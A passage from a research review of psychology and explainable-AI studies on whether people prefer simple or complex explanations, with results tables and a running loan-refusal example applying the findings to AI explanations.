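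One kind of option in the alien task resembles the lender's choice. "Tritchet's syndrome and Morad's disease" accounts for both of Treda's symptoms but includes a disease that isn't needed to explain them. Hardly anyone chose such an option. But participants could have rejected the extra disease because there was no separate evidence that Treda had it. The lender can't leave out the debt for that reason, because the debt is a fact from the applicant's file.

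The experiments apply more directly when an explanation of an AI system is an uncertain hypothesis. Suppose an engineer sees a model make two kinds of error, which could come from one fault or two separate ones. If engineers reason as Lombrozo's students did, most will look for a single fault even when two are twice as probable, and this preference would make them worse at the task. When two diseases were ten times as probable as one, students who chose one disease had about a 1 in 11 chance of being right.

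The range of sizes is also narrow. Participants compared explanations with one, two or three causes, and Lombrozo leaves open whether the preference would persist if every explanation had several causes. The results therefore give little reason to think people would prefer a circuit with 30 edges to one with 400. Lombrozo is an author of every study described here except those by Read and Marcus-Newhall and by Sehl and colleagues, and most of her studies use variants of one task. Researchers using other tasks have sometimes found a preference for more complex explanations.

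Lombrozo notes that social psychologists have studied whether people who have identified one cause go on to cite another, which is closer to the lender's question. Simplicity and probability cannot conflict here, because "low income" is true whenever "low income and high debt" is true. Someone who judged only by probability would have no reason to add the second cause, so people who do add it must value something else.

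## Evidence that people prefer explanations that say more than the minimum

When psychologists ask people to rate finished explanations rather than choose between rival diagnoses, the longer explanations often get higher ratings. The raters usually assume that the stated causes are true, much as a loan applicant does when reading the lender's letter. Some of the longer explanations in these studies name further causes, some describe how a cause works, and some include material irrelevant to what is being explained. If people like one kind of addition, that is weak evidence that they like the others.

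### Everyday questions with several causes

In 2017, Zemla and colleagues collected answers from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in plain language. They chose eight questions about history, public health, law and social policy, with three answers to each. Each of 235 participants read one of the 24 answers, rated how far they agreed that it was a good explanation, and then rated it on 20 other attributes. The researchers averaged each answer's ratings and calculated which attributes were associated with high quality ratings, allowing for differences between the questions.

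Answers that participants found more complex scored better, though Zemla and colleagues had expected complex answers to score worse. To see what kind of complexity mattered, they drew a causal diagram of each answer and counted its root causes.

| Property of the answer | Correlation with rated quality |
|---|---|
| How well its parts fit together | 0.82 |
| How well expressed it is ("articulation") | 0.79 |
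| Number of root causes | 0.64 |
| Number of words | 0.60 |
| Rated complexity | 0.49 |
| Average number of steps from a root cause to the explanandum | 0.08 |
| Gaps in the explanation | −0.65 |

Raters tended to prefer explanations with more root causes, whereas people favoured fewer root causes in the alien diagnoses. The number of steps had almost no correlation with the ratings, so the raters seem to have valued more separate causes rather than longer chains of causes.

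The results for length are harder to interpret. When Zemla and colleagues analysed the number of words and the number of root causes together, both predicted quality. When they added articulation, neither was a statistically significant predictor (p = 0.27 for words and p = 0.08 for root causes). Longer answers tended to be better expressed, and 24 answers are too few to separate the effects of three such closely related properties. The correlation between quality and rated complexity was also no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of attributes tested, although the researchers consider that correction too severe.

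Their second experiment varied the number of causes directly. For each of six questions, they wrote two explanations, A and B, with different causes, and joined them to make a third, AB. One of the questions, reproduced in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching* (Lim and Oppenheimer, 2020), was why China's population was not falling after 35 years of a one-child policy. Explanation A was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural people. Explanation B was that people were living longer and that wealthier couples could pay the fine for a second child. Ninety participants each read one version for every question, so 30 people rated each version.

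AB scored higher than A and B pooled for all six questions, though a weak A or B makes this easier by lowering the pooled score. AB scored significantly higher than the better of A and B for three questions. The difference was nearly significant for a fourth (p = 0.07) and small for the other two, which were about a plague and vaccines. AB never scored lower than A or B, and 75 of the 90 participants gave the AB versions higher ratings on average.

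AB was also about twice as long as A or B, and participants thought it was more detailed. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they preferred more causes or more text. A fourth version could have tested this by restating A's causes in different words to match AB's length. The additional causes would explain AB's higher score if this version had scored no better than A, whereas length alone would be enough to explain it if this version had scored as well as AB.

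The questions may also have favoured longer answers. Before reading an explanation, participants rated how many reasons or mechanisms a good answer should include, on a scale from 1 (only one) to 7 (many). The averages for the six questions ranged from 3.8 to 5.7, so people already expected several causes. Answering this question may also have drawn their attention to the number of causes. But most of the AB versions exceeded what participants had asked for, and Zemla and colleagues found no evidence that participants judged them worse for it.

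People may also have accepted causes without checking them. Zemla and colleagues point out that one explanation attributed China's growth partly to a falling death rate, when the rate had risen slightly since the policy began. The example is less clear than they suggest, because B said that people were living longer, and the crude death rate can rise in an ageing population even when that is true. Still, few raters probably knew the death rate or life expectancy, and readers who assume that every stated cause is true have little reason to object to another.

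### Why a second cause might help

Zemla and colleagues suggest that people want to feel that an outcome had to happen, and that each additional cause makes it seem more inevitable. Suppose each of two causes would produce the outcome 60% of the time, independently. With one cause present, the outcome has a probability of 0.6. With both, it has a probability of

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

The second cause also makes the explanation more likely to be wrong. If each cause independently has a 90% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 81%. Readers will prefer the longer explanation if they care about inevitability and the shorter one if they care about every part being true. In the alien task, each disease always produced its symptoms, so any adequate diagnosis already made the symptoms inevitable and an additional disease could not make them more likely.

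If this account is right, people should stop preferring explanations with more causes when the shorter explanation makes the outcome just as likely. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* provides some evidence that they do. Liquin and Lombrozo gave 544 adults a simple and a complex explanation with one of three causal structures.

| What the causes explain | Preference |
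|---|---|
| Two independent effects, by one cause or by two | Strong, for one cause |
| One effect, by one cause or by two that produce it jointly | Modest, for one cause |
| One effect, by one cause or by two that would each produce it alone | For two causes |

Liquin and Lombrozo also told some participants how common the causes were and how often they produced the effect, with equal figures for the two explanations. The preferences for one cause then weakened, and the preference for two causes sometimes turned into a preference for one. People therefore seem to prefer a second sufficient cause partly because they guess that it makes the effect more likely.

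The last structure in the table is the closest to the refused loan. An applicant who reads only "Your income is low" may doubt that this was enough for a refusal, and learning about the other two faults would remove the doubt. Telling her "We refuse every applicant with an income this low" would also remove it. The other faults would then not make the refusal seem any more inevitable, though knowing them would still help her with her next application.

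### Causes that are sufficient only together

Sometimes people choose an explanation with two causes because neither cause would be enough alone. Wang and Zhu (2019), in *The Preference for Joint Attributions Over Contrast-Factor Attributions in Causal Contrast Situations*, told 80 Chinese college students about an unmanned sailboat drifting on a river. A wind rises, and the current and the wind together carry the boat to a certain place. Half of the students also learned that the current alone had taken the boat somewhere else. All the students then chose what the boat's final position was due to.

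| Cause chosen | Heard only about the journey with wind | Heard about both journeys |
|---|---|---|
| The wind | 0 | 6 |
| The current and the wind | 31 | 30 |
| The current, the wind and the sailboat | 9 | 4 |

Nobody chose the current alone or the sailboat alone. Wang and Zhu conclude that people want an explanation that is sufficient for the effect and no larger. They count the 67 students who left out the sailboat as evidence against the idea that people simply prefer more complex explanations.

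This is one scenario, and the unneeded cause was odd. The 13 students who included the boat had some reason to, because a boat with a sail does catch the wind. Those who left it out may have thought that the boat had no influence, rather than that it was unnecessary to the explanation.

For the students who heard only about the journey with wind, "the current and the wind" is a minimal answer, because neither force alone would have carried the boat to that place. The others had to explain why the boat ended up there rather than where the current alone had taken it. The current was the same on both journeys, so the wind alone accounts for the difference, yet 34 of these 40 students included the current. If why-questions imply a contrast, as Miller holds, most of this group gave more than the question required.

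Wang and Zhu's second experiment used simpler events, such as a stone breaking a piece of glass. Most of another 80 students chose the joint influence of the stone and the glass over either one alone. Across the four events, 74% of answers were for the joint influence when the students read about one event alone, and 67% when they also read about a contrasting event, such as a stone failing to break a steel plate. Both factors are needed here too, since a piece of tofu would not have broken the glass. The result is therefore good evidence that people dislike explanations that leave out a necessary factor, but it doesn't show whether they like explanations that include unnecessary ones.

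### Longer explanations of a car's behaviour

People have also given higher ratings to longer explanations of a machine's behaviour. Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*, showed 54 people short animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. They told half of the writers that the car drove itself. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, with at least five ratings for each. Longer explanations scored higher for quality, as did those that raters thought mentioned more causes. Gyevnar and colleagues regard the finding about causes as a replication of earlier work on explanations that people produce naturally. The scores did not depend on whether the writer believed the car was autonomous.

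In one animation, the car turns right and stops for pedestrians at a crossing. The explanation "It was influenced a bit by the zebra crossing" scored 2 out of 5. A longer explanation, that the car had stopped to let two waiting pedestrians cross and had slowed because the turn was sharp, scored 4.78. The short explanation omits the pedestrians, who were the reason for the stop, so the two differ in content as well as length. Gyevnar and colleagues suspect that short explanations often came from writers who had made less effort. Because the writers chose their own lengths, the study can't show how shortening a good explanation would affect its score.

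The measure of quality may also have favoured length. It averaged ratings of whether the explanation was satisfying, seemed complete and had sufficient detail, and the last two are more or less direct judgements of whether there is enough content. However, the three ratings were closely correlated, so the satisfaction rating alone would probably have given a similar result.

Longer explanations were not always rated higher. When Gyevnar and colleagues asked writers to describe changes that would have made the car act differently, the answers averaged about 25 words, more than for the other types of explanation. But raters liked them slightly less, and additional words improved their scores less. Raters judged these answers as explanations of why the car had acted as it did, which was not what the writers had been asked to explain. The best predictor of quality was how much an explanation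 said about the car's goals, such as obeying the law or keeping pedestrians safe. Lengthening explanations without adding that kind of content may not bring the same benefit.

### Describing how a cause works

An explanation can also get longer without naming more causes, by describing the mechanism through which a cause produces its effect. *Not so simple! Causal mechanisms increase preference for complex explanations* (Zemla, Sloman and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments on such descriptions. When explanations included mechanisms, people kept less closely to the principle that an explanation should cite as few causes as necessary.

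The researchers argue that people often judge competing explanations by how likely they are to be correct, but that mechanisms give them something else to judge. An explanation with several causes contains more causal relations, so describing how they work can give a fuller account and a greater sense of understanding. Participants in the alien disease experiments may have preferred simple explanations partly because they learned that Tritchet's syndrome causes purple spots, but not how.

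A sense of understanding is a form of preference, and an explanation can produce it by describing a mechanism that had no part in the decision. Suppose the lender wrote, "Your debt is high, so repayments already take up much of your income and would leave too little for a new loan." The applicant may find this more satisfying than "Your debt is high". But the lender's rule doesn't include repayments, so the longer explanation is unfaithful to the decision, even though it describes why a sensible person might worry about debt.

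A description of a mechanism is redundant only for readers who could have inferred it. People who like explanations that describe a mechanism they did not know may therefore still dislike being told the obvious.

### Irrelevant additions

People sometimes rate an explanation more highly when it includes material that explains nothing. In 2008, Weisberg and colleagues gave people descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by a good explanation or a circular one. Some of the explanations also mentioned brain areas or brain scans that added nothing to the argument. People without expertise in neuroscience found the explanations more satisfying when they included this material, especially when the explanations were circular. Experts did not show the same bias. In 2015, Fernandez-Duque and colleagues again found that superfluous neuroscience raised ratings of both good and bad explanations,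 and that adding pictures of brain scans made no further difference. Superfluous neuroscience also raised ratings more than superfluous material from other sciences did.

Lim and Oppenheimer class references to neuroscience and mathematics among the influences on perceived quality that are hard to defend. Zemla and colleagues note that scientific jargon doesn't always change ratings. When technical language does raise them, the increase can't reflect a better explanation in any of the other senses. For example, mentioning the frontal lobes doesn't make a circular account of a finding more faithful or useful.

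The additions in all these studies gave the reader new information, even if it was irrelevant. The studies are therefore not evidence that the applicant would welcome "You do not earn enough" after "Your income is low". Some of the longer explanations of the blue car may have included repetition, but the researchers did not measure it separately.

People also include material the listener doesn't need when they write explanations themselves. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, asked participants to play a search-and-rescue robot inside a damaged building. Each participant had an accurate map, a planned route, and a copy of the outdated map that a teammate outside was using. They had to annotate the teammate's map to show the teammate that the route was possible and that no better one existed. There were 12 such routes to explain.

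Twelve participants could include whatever they thought relevant, and they mostly marked every difference between the two maps, including those that did not affect the route. The researchers told another ten to use as little information as they needed. Most of this second group's explanations were cardinally minimal, meaning they used the fewest corrections that could show the route was the best.

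The second group was following an instruction, so its results show that people can find a minimal explanation, not that they prefer to give one. The first group may have been thorough simply because, as Chakraborti and colleagues note, the maps differed in few places and participants had no time limit.

Some of the corrections that seemed irrelevant might have been useful later. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that an explanation that is minimal for one plan can stop working when the robot explains another. For example, the second explanation might reveal a newly opened corridor. If the teammate doesn't know that rubble blocks its far end, the corridor will look like a shortcut for the first journey, and the first route will no longer seem the best. A teammate who had been given every correction would not make this mistake, so whether a correction is redundant depends on how many plans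 the robot and its teammate will discuss.

Chakraborti and colleagues also gave explanations to 27 other people, who had to decide whether the robot's route was the best one. Most of those who asked for an explanation decided correctly, whether it listed all the differences or only the necessary ones. The final questionnaire covered the explanations as a whole, so it didn't measure which kind the participants preferred.

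### Matching the explanation to the event

The studies of everyday questions used complicated events such as the growth of a population, while the alien had two symptoms. Lim and Oppenheimer propose that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They tested this *complexity-matching* hypothesis with made-up events, such as a university having a great year.

| Study | Participants | Measure | Complex events | Simple events |
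|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 286 | Predicted complexity of a satisfying explanation (1 to 9) | 5.59 | 4.95 |
| 2 | 201 | Words in the explanations that participants wrote | 30.9 | 26.4 |
| 3 | 523 | Rise in satisfaction for each extra point of complexity | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 253 | Predicted complexity of a satisfying explanation (1 to 9) | 5.67 | 5.15 |

In the first three studies, the complex version of an event had three details and the simple version had one. In both versions, the university had entered a national top twenty. The complex version added that its graduates were finding places and its new students had excellent marks. All the differences in the table are statistically significant and in the direction Lim and Oppenheimer predicted.

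The third study is the only one in which people rated actual explanations, and Lim and Oppenheimer say that its support for matching is modest. Satisfaction rose with the complexity of the explanation even for simple events, though less steeply than for complex ones. If people wanted a match, their satisfaction should have fallen once the explanation became more complex than the event. Lim and Oppenheimer therefore suggest that people have two preferences, a general one for more complexity and another for explanations that match the event.

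The complex events also gave participants more to explain. An explanation of the university's ranking might not account for its graduates' success, so a longer explanation covering all three details need not be redundant. The fourth study addressed the difference in length by giving every event two details, which in the complex versions were one piece of good news and one of bad. But a single cause will rarely explain both a rise in the rankings and a fall in graduate employment, so the complex events may still have needed more causes.

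Participants mostly added detail. Those who wrote explanations in the second study cited about 1.3 causes whether the event was simple or complex, and used the extra words to say more about those causes. The explanations in the third study also had one or two causes each, and the ones that seemed complex went into greater depth. Lim and Oppenheimer's results are closer to the findings on mechanisms than to the comparison of A, B and AB, where the longer version had more causes.

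Matching an explanation's complexity to that of the event would be difficult to turn into a rule for the lender. A refusal could call for a short letter because it is a single decision, or a longer one because it rests on a file with three faults. Lim and Oppenheimer do not provide a common scale for comparing an event's complexity with its explanation's.

### Simplicity for the prior, complexity for the fit

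Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, start from the fact that a good hypothesis needs both a high prior and a high likelihood. They illustrate this with a plane crash. Either the landing system failed, or the wings and the engine both did. If each failure has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and they are independent, the single failure is 1,000 times as probable as the pair. But suppose witnesses also saw black smoke coming from the engine. If the crash and the smoke together had a probability of 1 in 10,000 given a failed landing system, and were certain given the other two failures, then

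posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio = 1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10

The pair of failures is now ten times as probable as the single one. Johnson and colleagues propose that people without such figures rely on two opposing rules of thumb, treating a simple explanation as having a higher prior probability and a complex one as fitting the evidence better.

To test this, they described elves whose diseases and symptoms followed the same pattern as those of Lombrozo's aliens. Participants answered on a scale from −5 (the elf with the single disease) to 5 (the elf with the pair of diseases). The average answer was −2.19 when they were asked which elf they would be more likely to pick at random, and 1.41 when they were asked which elf would be more likely to develop both symptoms.

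The information participants had did not justify the second answer. If each disease produced each of its symptoms 80% of the time, independently, the elf with one disease and the elf with two would each have a 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 probability of developing both symptoms. The result also conflicts with Vrantsidis and Lombrozo's disease task, in which people gave the single disease the higher likelihood. The idea that people take complexity as a sign of good fit is therefore less well supported than the idea that they take simplicity as a sign of a high prior.

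Johnson and colleagues predicted that people would give more weight to complexity when causes do not always produce their effects, and in social matters, where people think that events have many causes. They tested both predictions with 390 participants. In the table, −5 is the strongest preference for one cause and 5 is the strongest preference for two.

| How often causes produce their effects | Physical | Biological | Machines and other artefacts | Social |
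|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | −2.76 | −2.59 | −2.32 | −1.81 |
| Sometimes | −2.15 | −2.15 | −1.81 | −1.22 |

The preference for one cause weakened, as Johnson and colleagues had predicted, but it never became a preference for two. They acknowledge that they might have expected this reversal for some of the social questions, and suggest that the explicit probabilities made participants rely less on complexity.

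Knowing that some causes are hidden can strengthen the preference for simple answers. In *Paradoxical parsimony* (Gong, Valentin and colleagues, 2024), 90 people watched four potions being brewed and judged whether two visible ingredients affected the result. Sometimes a cloth hid one or two further ingredients. When it did, more people said that neither visible ingredient mattered, and fewer said that both did. This is reasonable, because a hidden ingredient can account for results that would otherwise need a complicated rule. The finding also fits the suggestion that people add causes until they feel nothing remains to be explained.

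These contextual effects do not fully explain why Zemla and colleagues found the opposite preference. Johnson and colleagues' participants leaned towards one cause even in the conditions least favourable to simplicity, while Zemla and colleagues' participants preferred explanations with more causes. Much of this difference probably comes from the tasks. Johnson and colleagues asked which of two rival hypotheses was more likely, whereas Zemla and colleagues asked how good a given explanation was. Zemla and colleagues suspect that their participants took the causes in the explanation for granted.

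## Whether shorter explanations help people use AI systems

Researchers have to measure task performance to find out whether longer explanations help people do more, because high ratings do not show this. The best-known experiments that measure it for explanations of different sizes date from 2018 to 2022. They used hand-written rules or small text classifiers, so they are better evidence about readers than about current AI systems.

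### Rule sets of different sizes

Doshi-Velez and Kim, who had called for tests of explanation size, both later worked on such experiments with a group at Harvard. The group's first report was *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan and colleagues, 2018). The group then recruited 900 people online for the experiments in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019).

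Participants saw the symptoms of an alien, a set of rules linking symptoms to suitable classes of drug, and a list of the drugs in each class. In a parallel version, the rules linked situations, such as weekends, to foods. Nobody could rely on prior knowledge, because the aliens were imaginary. Participants answered three kinds of question:

- *Simulation:* Which drug or food do the rules recommend?
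- *Verification:* Does a suggested drug or food fit the rules?
- *Counterfactual:* Would the answer change if one symptom or situation were different?

Each experiment varied one type of complexity:

- *Size:* The rule set had 2, 5 or 10 lines, and each line's output had 2 or 5 terms.
- *New concepts:* The rules used 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions, such as "nodding and sunny". The researchers either wrote the combinations out in full or gave them names and defined them separately.
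- *Repetition:* The terms that described the alien appeared between two and five times in the rules.

The table gives the estimated effect of each change on the time people took to answer correctly.

| Change to the rule set | Extra time, drugs | Extra time, foods |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.2 s | 1.0 s |
| One more term in each line's output | 2.4 s | 1.6 s |
| One more new concept | 6.0 s | 5.9 s |
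| Concepts named and defined instead of written out | 13.0 s | 7.9 s |
| One more repetition of the relevant terms | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds eight or nine seconds, and going from one new concept to five adds about 24 seconds. Lage and colleagues conclude that new concepts slow people most, followed by size and then repetition. Size had a statistically significant effect in only one of the two versions, and repetition did not have one in either.

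The ranking partly reflects how the researchers designed the questions. According to their fuller report, *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), participants had to work through every new concept to reach the answer, but they could skim the conditions on an extra line and move on if none applied. A concept that the answer did not depend on might have added much less time.

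Lage and colleagues were surprised that naming concepts did not help readers. Suppose a lender's rule book defines "overstretched" as "high debt with a missed payment" and uses the word in ten rules. The definition and the ten uses take 12 terms, while writing out both conditions each time would take 20. The shorter rule book might still be slower to use, because readers would have to look up the word. The researchers caution that the result may not hold for familiar concepts or ones the rules use often.

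None of the three types of complexity had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. The researchers had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. The researchers also excluded anyone who failed the practice questions, leaving 367 of the 900 participants. This removed many of the people most likely to make mistakes with a long rule set.

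A more complete explanation may be worth a few extra seconds. The loan officer who knows only that low income leads to refusal misjudges one of the eight possible files. If the alien results carried over to loans, a second line about debt and missed payments would add about a second per file and remove the error.

The experiments give some support to the argument that people process short explanations more easily, but they don't test whether memory sets a limit. Participants could see the rules throughout, and the analysis fitted a straight line to response times, so it could not show whether response times rise sharply once a rule set exceeds what a reader can hold in mind.

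Earlier studies had produced conflicting results. Lage and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which people found it harder to simulate longer models of house prices. They also cite a 2013 study by Kulesza and colleagues, in which more complete explanations helped people build an accurate picture of how a recommendation system worked. The results may differ because people were doing different tasks. A longer explanation gives people more to work through when they calculate a single output, but it may also include details they need when learning how a system behaves.

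### The same meaning in fewer symbols

A longer rule set usually contains more information, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from that of content. Logical formulas can avoid this problem because formulas of different lengths can have exactly the same meaning. For example, the lender's rule refuses an applicant with "low income, or both high debt and a missed payment". An equivalent version refuses an applicant with "low income or high debt, and also low income or a missed payment", which repeats "low income" and is harder to follow.

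In *Is Shortest Always Best?* (2023), Calò, Levy and colleagues searched for the shortest equivalents of logical formulas and converted them into English sentences. They used automatic measures and human evaluators to assess how comprehensible and fluent the sentences were. Shortening the formulas often improved the sentences, but Calò and colleagues conclude that it may not be the best strategy. Calò's later thesis, *Automatically Expressing the Meaning of Logical Formulae in Natural Language*, also leaves open whether the shortest formula is always the best starting point.

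A shorter explanation can be harder to understand. The sentence "Either your income is low or your debt is high, but not both" mentions each condition and then rules out the combination. A formula can express this more briefly by denying that the two conditions are equivalent. In English, that formula becomes "It is not the case that your income is low if and only if your debt is high," which most readers would have to work out.

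### How much of a text people need

Some AI systems explain a classification by showing the part of the text they based it on, called a rationale. Researchers often define a rationale as the shortest part that is sufficient for the model to predict the same label. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether the shortest rationales are also the most useful to people.

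They built a model called LimitedInk, which lets researchers choose the length of the rationale. One part of the model scores the words in their context and selects the most important ones, up to the chosen length. Another part classifies the text from those words alone. During training, the model minimises

prediction error + λ₁ × Σ |mᵢ − mᵢ₋₁| + λ₂ × (deviation from the chosen length)

Here *mᵢ* is 1 if the model keeps word *i* and 0 if it does not, and the two λ values weight the penalties. The middle term favours continuous phrases. Four adjacent words in the middle of a text add 2 to the sum, one for the start of the phrase and one for the end, whereas four separate words add 8.

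The researchers took 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly and produced rationales containing 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50% of each review. The 110 participants saw only the rationale and guessed whether the whole review was positive or negative. For comparison, the researchers also made versions with the same proportions of randomly chosen words from each review. No participant saw the same review twice.

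At a length of 10%, people guessed correctly 61% of the time with LimitedInk's rationales and 63% with random words. Random guessing would give 50%. The table shows how the results changed at greater lengths, using the F1 score. For positive reviews, this score combines the share of reviews people labelled positive that were positive with the share of all positive reviews that people labelled positive. The score for negative reviews works the same way. A perfect score is 1.

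| Share of the review shown | Negative reviews: LimitedInk | Negative reviews: random | Positive reviews: LimitedInk | Positive reviews: random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 50% | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The comparison with random words matters because people should do better with more text, however it is selected. LimitedInk's advantage over random words grew from 0.03 at 20% of the text to about 0.10 at 40%, so the longer rationales also contained better evidence than chance would provide. Shen and colleagues suggest that people had most of the information they needed at around 40%. Earlier methods had usually shown 10% to 30% of each review in the same collection.

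The shortest rationales did no better than random words, but it isn't clear that they did worse. Shen and colleagues report a significance test that compares which labels people chose, not how often those labels were right. The researchers also trained a separate model for each rationale length, so the short and long rationales explain different models.

A rationale that is sufficient for a classifier may not be sufficient for a person. In an example from the paper, a model relies on the word "life-affirming", which sounds positive but does not reflect the reviewer's opinion. A reader needs the surrounding sentence to know what the reviewer meant by it.

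Short highlights may still be useful despite the experiment's results. Users of a real system can often see the full text with the rationale marked, so they can check the context. The task also measured how well people could judge a review from fragments. Since the model was right about every review, participants could answer correctly without learning anything about how the model worked.

### Plausible rules and rules that people can apply

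*On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2019) separates two properties that researchers often combine under "interpretability". A model is more *comprehensible* than another if people make fewer mistakes when they apply it to new cases, which is a form of task performance. It is more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it, which is a form of preference.

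Learning algorithms found two rules for identifying poisonous mushrooms. The first classifies a mushroom as poisonous if it smells foul, and the second if it has a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring, and a silky stalk above the ring. The first rule covers 2,160 mushrooms in the data and the second covers 2,192, both without mistakes. A forager could apply the first rule more quickly, but Fürnkranz and colleagues suggest that longer rules like the second look more convincing.

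They offer several reasons for this. A long rule may give a fuller picture of a category. "It has a trunk" is enough to identify an elephant, but "heavy, large and grey, with big ears, tusks and a trunk" describes one better. People may also commit the *conjunction fallacy*, judging two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In a well-known experiment, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. 85% of participants thought she was more likely to be "a bank teller and active in the feminist movement" than "a bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

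Another possibility is that people misunderstand "and". "He invited friends and colleagues" usually means that he invited both groups, not just the people who belonged to both. Someone who reads a rule this way will think that adding a condition makes the rule cover more cases, when it actually covers fewer.

The researchers collected 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules to see whether people prefer longer rules. Each pair had a shorter and a longer rule that covered similar numbers of cases. They then repeated the experiment for two of the topics with people who had passed a test on the logical meaning of "and". The table shows the correlation between a rule's extra length and how strongly people preferred it. A value of 1 would mean preferences followed length perfectly.

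| Subject of the rules | Original experiment | After the test on "and" |
|---|---|---|
| Poisonous mushrooms | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Quality of life in cities | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Traffic deaths | 0.05 | Not reported |
| Film ratings | −0.01 | Not reported |

The correlations for mushrooms were statistically significant in both experiments, but the one for cities was significant only in the original. Misunderstanding "and" may therefore explain the preference about cities but not all of the preference about mushrooms. However, the share of people who failed the entry quiz for the mushroom task rose from 13% to 44% in the second experiment, so its participants may also have been better at logic in general.

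People sometimes preferred longer rules, but the experiments did not measure whether they could apply them. A 2011 study by Huysmans and colleagues, which Fürnkranz and colleagues cite, did measure this and found that larger models led to less accurate answers, longer response times and lower confidence. People can therefore find a longer rule more convincing even though it is harder to use.

People may also choose a longer rule because they overlook how few cases support it. In a further experiment on films, the researchers showed people how many films each rule covered and how often it was right. One rule predicted a bad rating for English-language films and was right for 518 out of 995, or 52%. A longer rule applied only to those released in 2010 and was right for 29 out of 55, or 53%. With only 55 films, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the one-point difference is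 almost no evidence that the longer rule is more accurate. Across the film rules, however, people preferred those with higher percentages, and the number of films had no significant effect on their choices. Longer rules tend to cover fewer cases and fit them more closely, so this habit would favour longer rules.

### The number of changes in a counterfactual

Methods for generating counterfactual explanations usually try to change as few features as possible. In *An Empirical Investigation of Users' Assessment of XAI Explanations*, Liedeker, Düsing and colleagues (2024) asked 280 people to rate explanations of a model that predicted credit risk. Each explanation mentioned one, two or three features. Some gave reasons for the prediction, some were counterfactuals, and some were counterfactuals with an added "even if" clause describing a change that would make no difference.

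Overall, people found explanations with two features the easiest to understand, but the effect of adding features depended on the type of explanation. Ordinary reasons became easier to understand with each additional feature, counterfactuals scored about the same regardless of the number, and explanations with an "even if" clause became harder to understand. The results therefore do not show that two features are best for explanations in general. People said an explanation was detailed enough about 35% of the time when it had one feature, 50% when it had two and 60% when it had three.

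In *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities*, Domnich, Veski and colleagues (2025) analysed ratings of 30 counterfactual explanations by 206 people, ten of whom they excluded. The table shows how much satisfaction, rated from 1 to 6, changed with each extra point for a given quality when the other ratings stayed the same.

| Rated quality | Change in satisfaction |
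|---|---|
| Trust that the change would produce the outcome | 0.36 |
| Feasibility of the change | 0.36 |
| Completeness | 0.17 |
| Complexity | 0.08 |

One of the explanations was that a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. It changes only one feature, so it would get the best possible score on a count of changes, but getting a degree takes years. The importance of feasibility suggests that people care about how difficult changes are as well as how many they have to make.

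Domnich and colleagues conclude that complexity is partly independent of satisfaction, but their complexity scale makes that hard to establish. The scale ran from −2 for "too simple" to 2 for "too complex", with 0 as the ideal. If satisfaction peaks at 0 and falls in both directions, a straight line through the ratings can be almost flat even when complexity matters a great deal. In the paper's charts, high satisfaction ratings clustered near 0, and low ones were more common at the extremes.

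Both studies recorded opinions. For evidence on performance, Domnich and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by Wang and Yin, in which counterfactual explanations helped people predict an AI system's decisions but did not reliably increase their trust in it. That experiment compared different types of explanation, so it doesn't show whether counterfactual explanations with fewer changes would have helped people predict the decisions better.

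### Removing redundant content

The studies discussed so far mostly compare explanations with more or less information. *Explainable agency* (Blom, Singh and colleagues, 2024) examines what kind of information people can do without. The researchers used a reasoning system that draws conclusions about the weather and about suspicious activity at sea, such as illegal fishing. The system records every step of its reasoning, and the researchers shortened these records by removing three types of content.

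| Content removed | Example | How people reacted to longer versions that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements and trivial logical steps | "We are told X, and therefore X holds" | No significant difference in ratings; 65% said that the longer version added nothing helpful |
| Background knowledge | 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25 degrees | Mixed; about 75% said that it added nothing helpful in one comparison, but some found it useful in others |
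| Rules that connect the facts to the conclusion | Why certain conditions cause fog | Most commented that the rules were helpful |

Blom and colleagues recruited 123 people online and analysed the answers of 111. Each participant saw pairs of explanations and rated them for qualities such as completeness and trustworthiness. The longer explanation usually scored higher, but not when the extra material was repetitive or obvious. The researchers conclude that the relevance of the information and how well it fits together matter more than whether an explanation is simple or complex.

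Whether background knowledge was useful in an explanation depended on the case. Participants did not need to be told that 35 is more than 25. But when the system predicted an outbreak of asthma during a thunderstorm, one participant found the humidity level useful because it explained how lightning and pollen could cause an attack.

Five experts with a background in defence gave similar answers. They disliked repetition and obvious steps, but one welcomed the definition of "illegal fishing activities" because it included activities that involved no fish. An expert may therefore need a rule that a system's designers would assume everyone in the field knew.

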